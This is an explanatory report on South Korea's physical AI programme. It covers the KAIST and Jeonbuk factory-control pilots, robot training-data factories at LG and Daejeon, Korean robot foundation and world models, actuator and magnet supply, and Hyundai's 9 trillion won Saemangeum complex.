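1. Connecting software collects signals from machines, conveyors, mobile robots and humanoids of different makes. It also reads the production plan from the factory's manufacturing execution system, the software that tracks orders and unfinished goods.
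2. The digital twin takes in the new data. It now contains the stopped machine, the position of every mobile robot and the parts waiting at each station.
3. The decision software generates new schedules and routes, such as sending the waiting parts to a second cutting machine. It combines mathematical optimisation with reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error, and with AI models that interpret images and instructions.
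4. The software runs the options in the digital twin to find out which of them would cause new queues or late orders.
5. The system sends the best option to the equipment as a set of jobs. One mobile robot gets a new destination, another waits, and the second cutting machine gets a longer list of work.
6. Sensors report what actually happened, and the cycle starts again. A human manager can give orders at any point.

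Engineers also use the twin for training before the system controls a real plant. Jang explained at a symposium in July that breakdowns and traffic jams are expensive to cause on purpose in a factory but cost almost nothing in a simulation (reported in 황, 2026, *장영재 KAIST 교수 "제조 피지컬AI는 공장 전체가 하나의 지능형 로봇 시스템"*).

The method works well only if the twin closely matches the plant. If the simulated robot takes 60 seconds for a trip and the real one takes 80, the schedule will fall behind after a few deliveries. KAIST's abstract lists transfer from simulation to reality as a subject for future research, along with scheduling under uncertainty and control of a wider range of equipment. Jang also says the industry needs standard interfaces, because robots, controllers and sensors from different makers follow different specifications. Without them, someone has to write software to connect each type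 of machine.

Jang wants customers to judge these systems by the output of the whole plant. One common measure is overall equipment effectiveness, which multiplies three percentages. A machine that runs 90% of the planned time, at 95% of its normal speed, with 98% of its products free of defects, scores about 84%. Better scheduling mainly raises the first two numbers, by cutting the time machines spend waiting for parts.

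The KAIST laboratory uses Korean sensors from CanTops, controllers from Mobensis, humanoids from Aeirobot and data software from MakinaRocks, according to Digital Today. KAIST hopes eventually to compete with Siemens of Germany and Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Unveils Integrated Solution for AI Unmanned Factory 'K-Dark Factory'*. A "dark factory" can run without people, and therefore without lights. The March event showed that Korean components can work together in a laboratory, but it is much harder to match the foreign companies' years of reliable operation in customers' plants.

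### Trials at three car-parts companies

The pilot also put equipment into working factories. Between August and December 2025, about 500 researchers collected data from three car-parts makers, built simulations, trained AI models and linked them to robots on the production lines, according to Money Today's *"A human hand went onto the rail," AI warned* (2026). *공장장은 AI, 로봇은 동료…전북 피지컬AI 심장부 가보니* (이, 2026) gives the changes at each company. The mobile robots in the table are wheeled carts that find their own way around the factory.

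| Company | Process | Equipment added | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DH오토리드 (DH Autolead) | Making steering wheels | Mobile robots between stations, automated assembly | Output up 7.4% |
| 대승정밀 (Daeseung Precision) | Cutting hydraulic control blocks | Mobile robots for materials, automated machining | Output up 11.4%, defect rate improved by 19.4% |
| 동해금속 (Donghae Metal) | Welding car-body parts | Mobile robots for materials, robot arms for loading | Output up 5.1%, production time down 10% |

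Output rose by 8% on average. This is well below the 30.1% from M.AX, but it is a more believable guide to what an ordinary supplier might get because the researchers published a figure for every company in the trial. The improvement in defects is relative, so a factory with 2 faulty parts in every 100 would be down to about 1.6.

These were before-and-after comparisons, so they cannot rule out other causes, such as larger orders or closer attention from managers while 500 researchers were involved. The pilot lasted five months, including installation, which left little time to measure steady production. The companies also received new carts, arms and software together, and mobile robots with ordinary scheduling might have achieved much of the same gain. Comparing that setup with the AI-controlled one would show how much the AI contributed.

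Neither account gives the cost of the equipment, so it is unclear whether a 5% rise in output would justify the investment. An extra 1% of output is worth up to 10 billion won to a company with sales of 1 trillion won, but at most 200 million won to a supplier with sales of 20 billion won. The supplier would have to pay for materials out of that amount, and would gain only if its customers wanted the additional parts.

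The equipment is easier to justify where people do not want to work. Money Today reported that one of the factories had so much dust and noise that workers wore two or three masks at once and left within two months. A robot that fills those jobs could be worth buying even if output stayed the same.

### What the main project funds

The full project began in 2026 and uses the 1.41 trillion won for regional AI conversion that the science ministry announced in July. The announcement does not give the split between Jeonbuk and South Gyeongsang. Kim Soon-tae, the software engineering professor who heads the work at Jeonbuk National University, said the aim was an operating system for whole factories.

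The project funds three lines of research in Jeonbuk. The first is the operating system, SDF-OCS, which has to connect equipment from different manufacturers with a company's existing production and accounting software. The second is the digital twins, and the third is a pair of AI models, one to monitor safety, efficiency and quality across a factory without workers and one to help different robots cooperate on a single process.

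The project tests technology at the university, then at participating companies, before offering it more widely. About 200 companies and research bodies joined this year's call for proposals. The telecoms company KT is to supply a small modular data centre for a dark factory in Jeonbuk Innovation City, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *KT, 전북혁신도시 ‘다크팩토리’ 인프라 구축…과기부 과제 참여* (2026). Computers near the production line can react faster than those in a distant data centre.

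In the university's laboratory, control software activated ten stations, from material supply to the finished-goods warehouse, when a researcher told it to start production. In another test, an alarm sounded when somebody put a hand on the line, and the system cleared the alarm once the hand was gone. Robot arms in the same laboratory can follow a spoken order to move a green hammer. For now they work with objects that have distinct shapes, such as hammers and screwdrivers, and are not yet ready to handle the soft cables and nearly identical clips used in a car plant.

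The university also plans a larger test site, a "metafactory" where more than 50 companies could try out equipment, but this project is at a much earlier stage. In November a regional agency, Jeonbuk Technopark, was still looking for a firm to plan the buildings of the Wanju test complex that will include the metafactory, according to *새만금·구미·완주·울산 등 피지컬 AI 공공사업 지역 확산* (박, 2026).

The researchers have also found old factories difficult to convert. Changing a line that already runs well is expensive, and some older machines have no interface that would let outside software control them. Lee Jun-woo, who manages the project at the state IT agency NIPA, said it would be easier to include physical AI in the design of a new plant. Kim said more companies than expected were planning new plants. Lee added that the team could not yet sell complete factories as a package.

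This is a problem for a programme meant to renew Korean manufacturing, because most suppliers will keep using their current buildings and machines for years. The Jeonbuk team proposes dividing a factory into functions such as material supply, transport, machining and assembly, testing each one separately and combining them as needed. An existing plant could then add mobile robots for transport without replacing its cutting machines. The three pilot companies did something similar.

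### Cars, ships, electronics and small suppliers

The science ministry wants to start with cars, precision manufacturing and shipbuilding, according to Financial News' *From Factory Brain to Muscles with Homegrown Technology* (2026). The industry ministry has a broader regional plan, which covers cars and machinery in Gwangju and Changwon; chips and displays in Cheonan, Cheongju and Gumi; and petrochemicals and steel in Ulsan and Yeosu.

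Car-parts makers look like the best early customers for factory-wide control. They make large numbers of similar parts and move them between many stations, so small cuts in waiting time add up. The only results from the Jeonbuk pilot also come from these companies. In shipyards, each hull section is large and somewhat different from the last, and skilled welders are hard to find, so robots that can adjust to a new drawing are more useful than a perfect schedule.

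Among electronics plants, chip and display factories already rely on overhead carriers and other automatic transport. KAIROS-X, an extended version of the KAIST system, is intended to coordinate such equipment. The opportunity there is better control of machines the companies already own. Home-appliance assembly still involves a lot of handwork on changing models, so humanoids could be more useful there if their hands are good enough.

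Small suppliers in all three industries have less money for experiments. Foreign equipment and software to run a factory cost hundreds of millions of won, according to Digital Today. The science ministry hopes that Korean software will make such systems affordable for small companies, but Digital Today gives no price for the Korean alternative.

In September the science ministry and the ministry for small businesses agreed to connect their programmes, so that a small manufacturer could use technology from the Jeonbuk project with a smart-factory grant. They would also create a support scheme specifically for physical AI, according to 성 (2026), *정부, 중소 스마트공장에 '피지컬 AI' 심는다*. Part of this is still only a plan, since in November a state agency for small-business technology was only beginning to study how to spread physical AI among small manufacturers.

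A humanoid that costs 150 million won and lasts five years works out at 30 million won a year before repairs, software and supervision. If it works half as fast as a person, matching that person's annual output on one shift would cost 60 million won. Running the robot for a second shift would bring this back to 30 million, provided that it still lasted five years. A grant for 70% of the price would reduce the supplier's share to 45 million won, or 9 million a year. On these rough assumptions, a subsidised humanoid could pay for itself even at a modest speed, but an unsubsidised one would need to work long hours with few breakdowns.

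### Where fixed automation still does better

*지능형로봇이 바꾸는 산업현장* (2026), a report by Samil PwC's research institute (삼일PwC경영연구원), argues that fixed machines remain the better choice for work that repeats exactly. A machine that does one job needs no legs or battery, and its engineers can optimise every movement for speed.

Reliability matters more than speed on a production line. Suppose a humanoid fits one part a minute and succeeds 99% of the time. In an eight-hour shift it makes 480 attempts and fails about five times, and each failure may stop the stations behind it. To fail only once in a five-day week, it would need a success rate of about 99.96%. A factory manager can learn almost nothing about which of those rates a humanoid achieves from a video of it completing a task ten times in a row.

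삼일PwC경영연구원 found that AI robots still struggled to handle exceptions, perform consistently over long periods and do tasks that depend on physical contact. It cites a 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that reliable, fully autonomous physical AI is at least five to ten years away. AI has improved quickly since then, so that estimate may be too long. But robots can be commercially useful long before they are fully autonomous. The institute advises companies to start with individual tasks that robots can already do dependably, such as carrying parts and checking equipment, while workers keep the final decisions.

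Humanoids could be most useful where the Jeonbuk project has run into trouble. A humanoid could load an old machine that has no digital interface and work its door, lever and start button, without any change to the machine. If one robot could tend several such machines, its slowness would not matter much, because each machine would spend most of its time cutting or pressing while the robot was elsewhere. A small supplier might find that cheaper than buying new equipment, but it would have to meet the safety rules and, in plants with strong unions, get the workers' consent.

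## Training data, AI models and parts for Korean-made robots

To make humanoids for its own factories, South Korea needs recordings of work, AI models that learn from those recordings, affordable motors and robot hands, and people who can combine these into a working machine. The Master part of the 3M strategy covers most of these needs, and the science ministry has its own programme for AI models.

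| Need | What the government has promised | Related line in the 2027 bill (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data factories for ten industries | 45 |
| AI models | A Korean robot foundation model and a general-purpose physical AI model | about 55, for the general-purpose model |
| Parts | Research programmes for actuators, hands and sensors | 37 |
| People | 10,000 robot specialists in five years | 40, for a training centre |

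These budget lines total about 177 billion won, or $115 million at the exchange rate behind the plan's headline figure. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that makes only robot AI models, raised $600 million in one funding round in November 2025. With so much less money, the Korean state will probably achieve the most by paying for things that companies would not provide themselves, such as shared data.

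Before the June plan, a government programme of August 2025 had already promised research on robot AI models and key parts, according to *피지컬 AI 1등 국가를 위한 정부와 기업의 역할* by 조, an analyst at the broker DS Investment & Securities. 조 also urged the state to build large data sets from irregular, changing workplaces and give them to companies.

### How people record training data for robots

Suppose a robot has to learn to fit a hose to a washing machine. The usual process has five steps:

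1. An operator wears a headset and holds two controllers, and the robot's arms copy the operator's movements. A computer saves the camera images, the angle of every joint and the operator's commands, often dozens of times a second. Alternatively, a worker does the job by hand while wearing cameras and sensor gloves. That is quicker, but software then has to convert human finger movements into ones the robot can make.
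2. Staff label the recording. They add an instruction such as "fit the grey hose", mark where each stage begins and remove or flag failed attempts.
3. Engineers multiply the recording in a simulation by changing the position of the hose, the lighting or the background.
4. A computer trains the model to predict the operator's next movements from the images and the instruction. If the operator moved the elbow from 40 to 43 degrees and the model predicted 41, the training software adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for millions of recorded moments.
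5. Engineers test the model on a real robot, with hoses in positions that the recordings did not include. When the robot fails, an operator takes over, and the correction becomes new training data.

Developers of language models could start with text that people had already written, but hardly anyone had a reason to record the joint angles and finger forces of a robot fitting a hose. Online videos show plenty of manual work, but they contain no robot commands and rarely show how hard a person is pressing. Data recorded on one robot also transfers imperfectly to another, because a five-fingered hand can do things that a two-fingered gripper cannot.

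To illustrate this shortage, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said at the June briefing that bringing physical AI to the level of today's language models could take 100,000 years at the current pace, according to Herald Business. The number probably comes from a comparison of reading time that the roboticist Ken Goldberg published in *Science Robotics* in 2025. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 15 trillion word fragments, or some 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 90,000 years to read them.

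The figure therefore roughly measures how much text there is, but it is a poor forecast for robots, because many robots can record at once and an hour of video and joint movements contains far more information than an hour of reading. Robot models can also start from what other models have learned from text and pictures.

### The first data factories

The government intends to build the plan's ten data factories from 2027. LG Electronics already runs a data factory in southern Seoul, with 10,000 square metres across four floors. In one area, LG's CLOiD robot carries, stacks and assembles parts in a copy of the company's washing-machine plant in Tennessee. Another area imitates a home.

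LG plans to have several hundred robots at its data factory by the end of 2026. It expects to have 100,000 hours of training data by then and about 500,000 by the end of 2027, according to 황 (2026), in *LG전자, '로봇 두뇌' 키우는 데이터팩토리 본격 가동⋯내년 50만시간 확보*. These totals combine real recordings with simulated data, so they do not measure how much work the robots have done.

On 3 December 2026 the industry ministry and LG opened the site to start-ups and universities. The ministry and LG will produce 60,000 hours of movement data and release it free of charge, according to 안 (2026) in *로봇 상용화 지원사격"…LG전자 6만시간 개방·정부 전주기 전략 시동*. The deadline is 2030, according to 吳 (2026) in *韓國攜手 LG 電子建資料工廠 拚 2030 年產出 6 萬小時機器人動作數據*, and the data will go to members of the M.AX alliance's robot division. The recordings are to cover 30 standard processes in nine industries, which 류 (2026), in *LG전자 양재 데이터팩토리, 산-학-연에 개방한다*,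 lists as logistics, electronics, pharmaceuticals, food, textiles, cars, batteries, shipbuilding and chemicals.

The science ministry opened a smaller site in Daejeon in November with two state research institutes, KIMM for machinery and ETRI for electronics. Its 12 robots record movements ranging from single arm and leg motions to whole-body tasks, according to Seoul Shinmun's *로봇에 ‘일 하는 법’ 학습시킨다* (2026). If each robot recorded for four hours a day, 250 days a year, the site would produce 12,000 hours of recordings annually.

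By the same arithmetic, 15 robots could produce the promised 60,000 hours in four years. That target is low for a building with hundreds of robots, and low by international standards. The American start-up Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of real recordings and was adding 10,000 a week, a rate that would reach South Korea's 2030 target in six weeks.

Sixty thousand hours could still be useful if the recordings are good. Spread evenly, they would give each of the 30 processes 2,000 hours, or 240,000 demonstrations of half a minute. A developer could learn a lot about fitting hoses from that, provided the demonstrations included different hoses, machines and workers rather than repeating one easy case.

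Operators' wages are unlikely to be the main expense. If every usable hour took two paid hours at 20,000 won an hour, the full 60,000 hours would cost 2.4 billion won. Robots are more expensive. The 45 billion won for data factories in 2027 would buy 300 humanoids at the 150 million won each that the government has budgeted elsewhere, with nothing left for buildings or staff. Ten sites sharing that money equally would get 4.5 billion won each, so most will start small or need a company to share the cost.

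The government plans to set standards for data sets and their quality by March 2027. If one laboratory's camera clock runs a tenth of a second behind its joint sensors, a model trained on its recordings will learn to react at the wrong time. Developers also need to know which way each joint turns and where each camera was placed. LG will have recorded a large amount of data before the standards exist, so some of it may need conversion.

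Working robots could eventually supply far more data than the special sites. 吳 reports that the government will add data collection to about 1,700 robots it is placing with public bodies. If each robot recorded for one hour a day on 250 days a year, together they would produce 425,000 hours a year, seven times the 2030 target. Much of that data would show patrols and deliveries, which teach a robot little about assembly, and privacy rules will limit recording around people.

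### Is Korea's factory data an advantage?

Samil PwC argues that AI models may become available to everyone, while production data from real factories will remain hard to copy. Bae made a similar argument in June, citing South Korea's manufacturing base. If they are right, the country could make better factory robots than countries with stronger AI companies but fewer factories.

Much of the data that factories already store is useless for teaching a humanoid. A press, for example, records its temperature and pressure, which help software predict a breakdown but don't show how to grip a hose. The roughly 392,000 industrial robots in Korean plants do produce records of joint movements, but most of them repeat the same path all day, so further cycles add almost no new information.

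Most of the knowledge that robot developers lack is unrecorded, such as how an experienced worker frees a jammed clip or notices that a part feels wrong. LG intends to turn its skilled workers' know-how into training data, according to *엔비디아 매디슨 황, LG '로봇 훈련소' 찾았다…클로이드 12년치 데이터 학습* (권, 2026). South Korea's advantage is therefore access to such workers and their production lines, and individual companies control that access.

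Manufacturers have good reasons to refuse to let cameras record their production lines. A recording can reveal how long a step takes, how many parts fail and how the line works. The company that allows the recording bears that risk, while its competitors share the benefit. The national AI action plan acknowledges that nobody can use unpublished industrial data without the owner's consent. To encourage sharing, the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) recommends tax credits, priority access to government computers and extra points in bids for state projects.

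LG's top priority is improving its own robots, though 황 reports that it may later sell data and build data factories for other companies. It has agreed to help produce 60,000 free hours of data by 2030 and plans to hold about 500,000 hours by the end of 2027. LG would benefit from giving away enough data to make its formats and methods the Korean standard, but not from sharing recordings that would help a rival make a better washing-machine robot.

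Data that companies share still needs processing before AI models can use it. In October officials were preparing a three-stage system for turning raw factory records into data ready for AI training, according to 이데일리's *제조 데이터 수집만으론 부족…AI 학습용 3단계 관리 추진* (2026). The June plan also includes a national system for managing manufacturing data, as 아이뉴스24's *'제조AI'에 국가 역량 집결* (2026) reports. These systems make shared data easier to use, but they don't give reluctant companies a new reason to share it.

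Rivals that lack factories can also collect training data on copies of production lines. LG built a copy in Seoul of a production line in Tennessee, and an American or Chinese company could just as easily copy a typical Korean assembly station. Copying a shipyard or a working chip plant would be much harder. South Korea therefore has a stronger data advantage over the United States in shipbuilding than in home appliances.

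South Korea has no such advantage over China, which installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and builds more ships. To compete, Korean companies would have to share more data than Chinese companies do, or record harder and more valuable work. The M.AX alliance could help by giving the best data only to members that contribute their own, because unconditional access rewards companies that wait for others to share.

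### From camera images to joint movements

Most robot foundation models of 2025 were vision-language-action models. These take in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and produce movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, so it can recognise a hose and interpret the word "grey" before it has controlled a robot.

Nvidia's paper *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a model of this type for humanoids. One part interprets the images and the instruction about ten times a second. A faster part combines that result with the current joint angles and computes the next 16 small movements at once. This faster part starts with random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a smooth path, a technique that image generators also use. Motor controllers in the joints then carry out the movements, and the model processes new images and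 computes the next set.

Planning a short sequence of movements keeps the arm from jerking after every image. But the robot then briefly acts on old information, so it can make a mistake if a hose slips just after the camera takes a picture. Touch sensors help, but many models rely mainly on cameras.

Variety in the training data can matter more than quantity. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, also from 2025, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots doing household work, and the rest came from other robots, images and text. South Korea may therefore be able to make good progress with a small but varied collection of data. But factory robots need to be more reliable than household ones, because a single loose hose makes a washing machine faulty, whereas a robot that leaves one plate in the sink has still done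 a useful job.

Later that year, the company trained robots on their own attempts and operators' corrections as well as on demonstrations, according to *π\*0.6* (2025). This more than doubled the amount of work the robots finished in a given time on some of the hardest tasks. The result is good evidence for the Korean government's idea that deploying robots early will improve them, provided companies send the recordings back to the developers. The science ministry's project in South Gyeongsang aims to feed new factory data back into training within 24 hours, according to bangkokbiznews' *เกาหลีใต้ลงทุน 1.64 หมื่นล้านบาท* (2026).

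### What a world model adds

A vision-language-action model predicts what a robot should do, and a world model predicts what will happen if the robot does it. Given an image of a hose and a command to pull, a world model might generate a short video of the hose bending and coming loose. A digital twin of a factory also predicts outcomes, but engineers build it from measurements and rules, whereas a world model learns mostly from video.

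Developers can use such predictions to produce extra training data, test a robot's AI before trying it on a real machine, or choose the best of several possible movements. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) used predictions to choose movements. The researchers trained the model on over a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories could then pick up and move objects by planning with the model, without training data from those laboratories. The tasks were simple, but the result suggests that ordinary video can replace some of the expensive robot data.

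Synthetic data can also help. Nvidia reported that it generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours for GR00T N1, and that adding them to real data improved the model's performance by 40%. But a simulation can get the physics wrong. If a simulated hose is too stiff, the robot will learn a grip that fails on a real one, and more hours of the same simulation will not correct the mistake. Soft cables and tight-fitting parts, which are common in factories, are especially difficult to simulate.

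Newer research has begun to merge the two types of model. Nvidia's *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) used a single video model to predict both future images and the robot's movements. It did more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models on new tasks and in new surroundings. The science ministry's decision to base its physical AI model on a world model therefore looks sensible, though others already have working systems.

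### Who builds the Korean models

Several projects have similar names. Their dates and budgets overlap only partly:

| Project | Led by | Money | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model for industrial humanoids | Industry ministry and the M.AX alliance | No separate sum | 2028 |
| World model and robot foundation model technology | LG, for the government | 34 billion won over two years | 2028 |
| General-purpose physical AI model based on a world model | Science ministry | about 55 billion won in the 2027 bill | Mid-2029 |
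| Manufacturing AI foundation model | Industry ministry | Part of 120 billion won in the 2027 bill | 2031 |

The LG project began in June 2026 and is meant to reduce reliance on foreign simulation platforms (Wang, 2026, *South Korea taps LG to localize robot simulation tech*). The 120 billion won also pays for research on factories that one AI system would run (황), and the model may end up being used more to control production lines than to control humanoids. The mid-2029 date is based on Bae's promise in June to deliver a general-purpose model within three years. Versions for particular industries are to come afterwards.

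The science ministry had already announced a physical AI strategy in March, built around three basic technologies and three large projects. *정부, 3대 기반기술 개발·메가 프로젝트로 'K-피지컬 AI' 확보* (박, 2026) calls those projects "mega projects" too, but they are separate from the Three Mega-Projects of June.

Humanoids are due to go on sale in 2028, about a year before the general-purpose model and before any industry version of it. The first machines will therefore have to run on the M.AX alliance's model, a company's own model or an adapted foreign one. A robot maker with orders to fill is likely to choose whichever works best, and it would have to retest every task if it switched models later.

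Training an ordinary robot model does not take an enormous computer. Nvidia used about 50,000 processor-hours for GR00T N1, which a cluster of 1,000 processors could supply in roughly two days. World models take far more computing. For its Cosmos models, Nvidia used 20 million hours of raw video and a cluster of 10,000 processors over three months. If the cluster was always busy, that is about 430 times as much computing as GR00T N1 took.

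The national AI action plan recommends that the government acquire at least 50,000 advanced processors by the end of 2028. Training a model on the scale of Cosmos would use a fifth of them for three months. That is possible, but the same processors are also needed for language models and scientific research. With about 55 billion won for the first year, the ministry will probably achieve more by adapting an existing open model than by building one from scratch.

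Korean companies already depend on foreign tools to produce the training data that are meant to free South Korea from foreign models. LG multiplies the recordings from its data factory using the American company Nvidia's Omniverse simulation software, Cosmos world models and Isaac robot development platform. The two groups are also building a computing centre to train and simulate LG's robots (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA and LG Group Build an AI Factory to Advance Physical AI*).

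Nvidia publishes its GR00T and Cosmos models for others to download and adapt, so Korean engineers can keep using the versions they have. The real recordings also remain useful if LG changes its software, whereas a model can be out of date within a year, so the data factories look like a safer use of public money than the national model. The reasons for building a Korean model are security and bargaining power, since a country with a decent alternative can refuse bad terms even if the foreign product is somewhat better.

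### Actuators, hands and sensors

Every joint of a humanoid needs an actuator. Electric motors are most efficient when they spin fast, but a robot's elbow must move slowly and forcefully. A gear with a ratio of 100 to 1 reduces 3,000 revolutions a minute to 30 and multiplies the turning force nearly a hundredfold. A sensor measures the joint's angle, and a controller adjusts the motor's current many times a second. Even a little play in the gear causes an error that grows along the arm, so the fingers can miss a small clip by several millimetres.

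Hyundai Mobis, the car-parts maker that is to supply actuators for Hyundai's humanoids, estimates that actuators make up more than 60% of a humanoid's materials cost. On that estimate, cutting actuator prices by a third would reduce the total materials cost by at least 20%. In 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that hands account for roughly a sixth of the parts cost of Tesla's Optimus humanoid. The two shares overlap because hands contain actuators. The cost of sensors is also hard to separate, because joints, hands and feet all contain them.

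The 45% share of Korean-made parts is an average, and dependence on imports is most serious for precision gears and magnets. Korean robot makers buy many of their precision gears from Japan, where Harmonic Drive Systems is a leading producer. Their motors need strong permanent magnets, and the Korea International Trade Association found in early 2026 that nearly 90% of South Korea's imports of these magnets came from China. If China withholds them, production can stop even when the actuators count as domestic parts. On 5 December 2026, 商傳媒, a Taiwanese news agency, reported that China was sharply cutting robot exports and that humanoid makers elsewhere could lose their supply of parts.

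South Korea already has companies that make robot parts. Robotis makes complete actuators under the name Dynamixel, which university laboratories in many countries use. LG Electronics owns a minority stake in Robotis and plans to make actuators itself. SPG and SBB Tech make precision gears. These companies' main difficulty is low order volume. Hyundai's Atlas humanoid has 56 independently moving joints, according to 조, so building 1,000 equally complex humanoids a year would take only 56,000 actuators. Split among several sizes and suppliers, that is a small order by car-parts industry standards.

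Hands are harder to engineer because a human-sized hand has to fit a dozen or more small motors or cables into very little space, grip firmly without crushing a part, and survive thousands of knocks a day. Tesollo and Wonik Robotics make robot hands in South Korea, and LG Innotek, LG's components company, has an area in the Seoul data factory for training robot hands. For many factory jobs, a two-fingered gripper is cheaper and lasts longer, so parts makers might sell more in the next few years by improving grippers than by imitating the human hand.

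Sensors range from ordinary cameras, which Korean companies make in large numbers, to force and touch sensors, which are much less common. The Korean company Aidin Robotics makes sensors that measure force and torque at a robot's wrist or ankle. A robot can use them to detect when a plug has caught on the edge of its socket, then try again. A camera often cannot detect this because the robot's hand blocks its view.

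If the research programmes for actuators, hands and sensors shared the 37 billion won for 2027 equally, each would receive about 12 billion won. That could pay for a few good prototypes and for the long-term testing that small suppliers struggle to afford, but not for large factories.

Domestic parts could also make the robots more expensive at first. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that building an Optimus without Chinese suppliers would raise its parts cost from about $46,000 to $131,000. South Korea's increase should be smaller because it would not have to replace everything. The government wants mass production to begin in 2028 but is not aiming for 80% Korean parts until 2030, so the first humanoids will probably contain many imported parts. A robot maker that switched sooner would have to charge more than its Chinese competitors or earn less on each machine. Of the three research programmes,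 the one for actuators is the most likely to succeed, because actuators account for most of the cost and Korean companies already sell them.

### Training 10,000 specialists

The target of 10,000 robot specialists in five years averages 2,000 a year. Samil PwC lists a target of 100,000 people for the chip industry. "Specialist" could cover a researcher who designs a robot foundation model, an engineer who adjusts actuators or a technician who keeps humanoids running in a car plant. A technician may be ready after some months of training, but someone who begins a doctorate in 2027 might finish only as the five years end.

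The new physical AI training centre's 40 billion won for 2027 would come to 20 million won per person if it taught 2,000 people a year, enough for a serious practical course with access to robots. The 200 humanoids budgeted for colleges and research institutes would also let more students work on real machines. The industry ministry plans an "M.AX Academy" for AI staff in manufacturing, although its graduates may not work with robots.

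Companies have also started their own courses. Tesollo and Megazone, the parent of a cloud-computing company, agreed in July to work together on technology and training for robot grippers and hands, according to 강 (2026), in *메가존, 테솔로와 MOU 체결…피지컬 AI 기술 협력 및 인재 양성*. Such courses are useful because a mechanical engineer may know little about training AI models, and an AI graduate may never have repaired a gear. The number of people with both skills who still work in Korean robotics a few years later would be a better measure of success than 10,000 certificates.

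## Hyundai's robot and AI complex at Saemangeum

Hyundai Motor Group, the conglomerate behind the Hyundai and Kia car brands, plans to spend about 9 trillion won at Saemangeum, near the city of Gunsan on the west coast. This is the largest company project the government has tied to its robot plans. Most of the money is for a data centre that will serve self-driving cars as well as robots. Only 0.4 trillion won is for making robots, and work on the robot plant will not start before 2028.

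### How the 9 trillion won divides

Hyundai Motor Group (2026) announced the investment on 27 February 2026, four months before the Three Mega-Projects. It signed a memorandum of understanding with the central government and Jeonbuk, the province that contains Saemangeum. Such a memorandum records the parties' intentions and does not normally oblige a company to spend the money.

The amounts in the table come from that announcement. Some of the dates are newer and come from Gunsan's city government, as *현대차그룹, 새만금사무소 개소…9조 대형 프로젝트 본궤도* (임, 2026) reported in October.

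| Part | Trillion won | Share | Construction starts | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centre | 5.8 | 65% | March 2027 | In service in early 2030 |
| Solar power | 1.3 | 15% | Late 2027 | First facilities in 2029, a gigawatt by 2035 |
| Hydrogen plant | 1.0 | 11% | Late 2027 | 2029, with later expansion |
| Robot plant and parts cluster | 0.4 | 4.5% | 2028 | 2029 |
| "AI hydrogen city" | 0.4 | 4.5% | No date | No date |

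The individual investments add up to 8.9 trillion won, which Hyundai rounds to 9 trillion. The robot plant and parts cluster would cost about $280 million at the exchange rate of February 2026, when Hyundai announced the investment. Hyundai wants to finish them in 2029 and make about 30,000 robots a year, but it has not said when production will begin or how quickly it will reach that output.

The 400 billion won investment works out at 13 million won for each robot of yearly capacity. Hyundai's new electric-car plant in Ulsan costs about 2 trillion won for 200,000 cars a year, or 10 million won per car. By that comparison, 400 billion won is a reasonable price for an assembly plant, since robots are much smaller than cars. That amount leaves little for the suppliers' factories in the parts cluster, so the suppliers will probably have to pay for most of those.

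Hyundai also expects the whole investment to create 71,000 jobs in South Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *Stock Surges and Record-Breaking Investment Unveiled* (2026) explains that this estimate uses the Bank of Korea's input-output tables, which show how much each industry typically buys from the others. It therefore includes jobs in construction, at suppliers and in the shops where these workers spend their wages. If the robot plant's share of the jobs matched its share of the investment, it would support about 3,200 jobs, many of them outside Jeonbuk.

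### What the June plan added

The government was helping Hyundai before June. In March the prime minister's office formed a task force on Saemangeum to arrange long-term land leases, special economic zones and state-backed finance, according to 아이뉴스24's *엔비디아 품은 현대차 '새만금 AI'* (2026).

The Three Mega-Projects then made Saemangeum one of two national bases for robot production and put Hyundai's plant under the Mass Production heading of the 3M strategy. The day after the briefing, 뉴스웨이's *'대한민국 대도약 3대 메가 프로젝트', 현대차 새만금 프로젝트 힘!* (2026) reported that business circles expected this to speed up the project. In late October, Hyundai's vice chairman, Chang Jae-hoon, was still describing a 9 trillion won investment with the same five parts, according to 최's *현대차그룹, 9조원 투자 '새만금 AI 밸리' 구축 속도* (2026).

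The June plan therefore gave an existing project higher priority and possibly some customers, but it brought no extra Hyundai money to Saemangeum. If the government buys 15,000 AI robots by 2030, that demand could matter, since it equals half the Saemangeum plant's planned annual output. But most of those purchases would come before the plant could supply many robots, and Hyundai would have to compete for the rest.

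In July, Hyundai pledged 42 trillion won of new money over ten years for the south-east, to be spent on an AI-based manufacturing hub, aircraft, small nuclear reactors and other businesses. ZDNet Korea's *정의선 회장 "현대차그룹, 자동차 넘어 피지컬 AI 기업으로"* (2026) adds this to the Saemangeum pledge and gives a total of 51 trillion won for physical AI bases, although much of the south-east pledge has little to do with robots.

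### How the robot foundry would work

The idea of a robot foundry comes from the chip industry, where firms such as Nvidia design processors and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. The customers at Saemangeum would be small and medium-sized companies that can design a robot but lack manufacturing know-how, according to Star News Korea (2026). Hyundai did not name any customers in its February announcement.

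Suppose a start-up has developed a hospital delivery robot and expects to sell 300 a year. It has built its first 20 by hand, and each took a week. Foundry engineers would probably first change the design so that people and machines can assemble it quickly, for instance by replacing a dozen machined brackets with one moulded part. They would then find suppliers, build a trial batch and test it until they knew which parts wore out first. The start-up would place its order for the year only after these tests.

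The start-up would save the cost of a building, test equipment and a purchasing department, which the foundry can share among many customers. It would still pay for moulds and fixtures that fit only its robot. If those cost 300 million won, spreading the expense over the first 300 robots would add 1 million won to the cost of each. A foundry makes small production runs cheaper, but the robots will still cost more than ones that a Chinese company makes by the tens of thousands.

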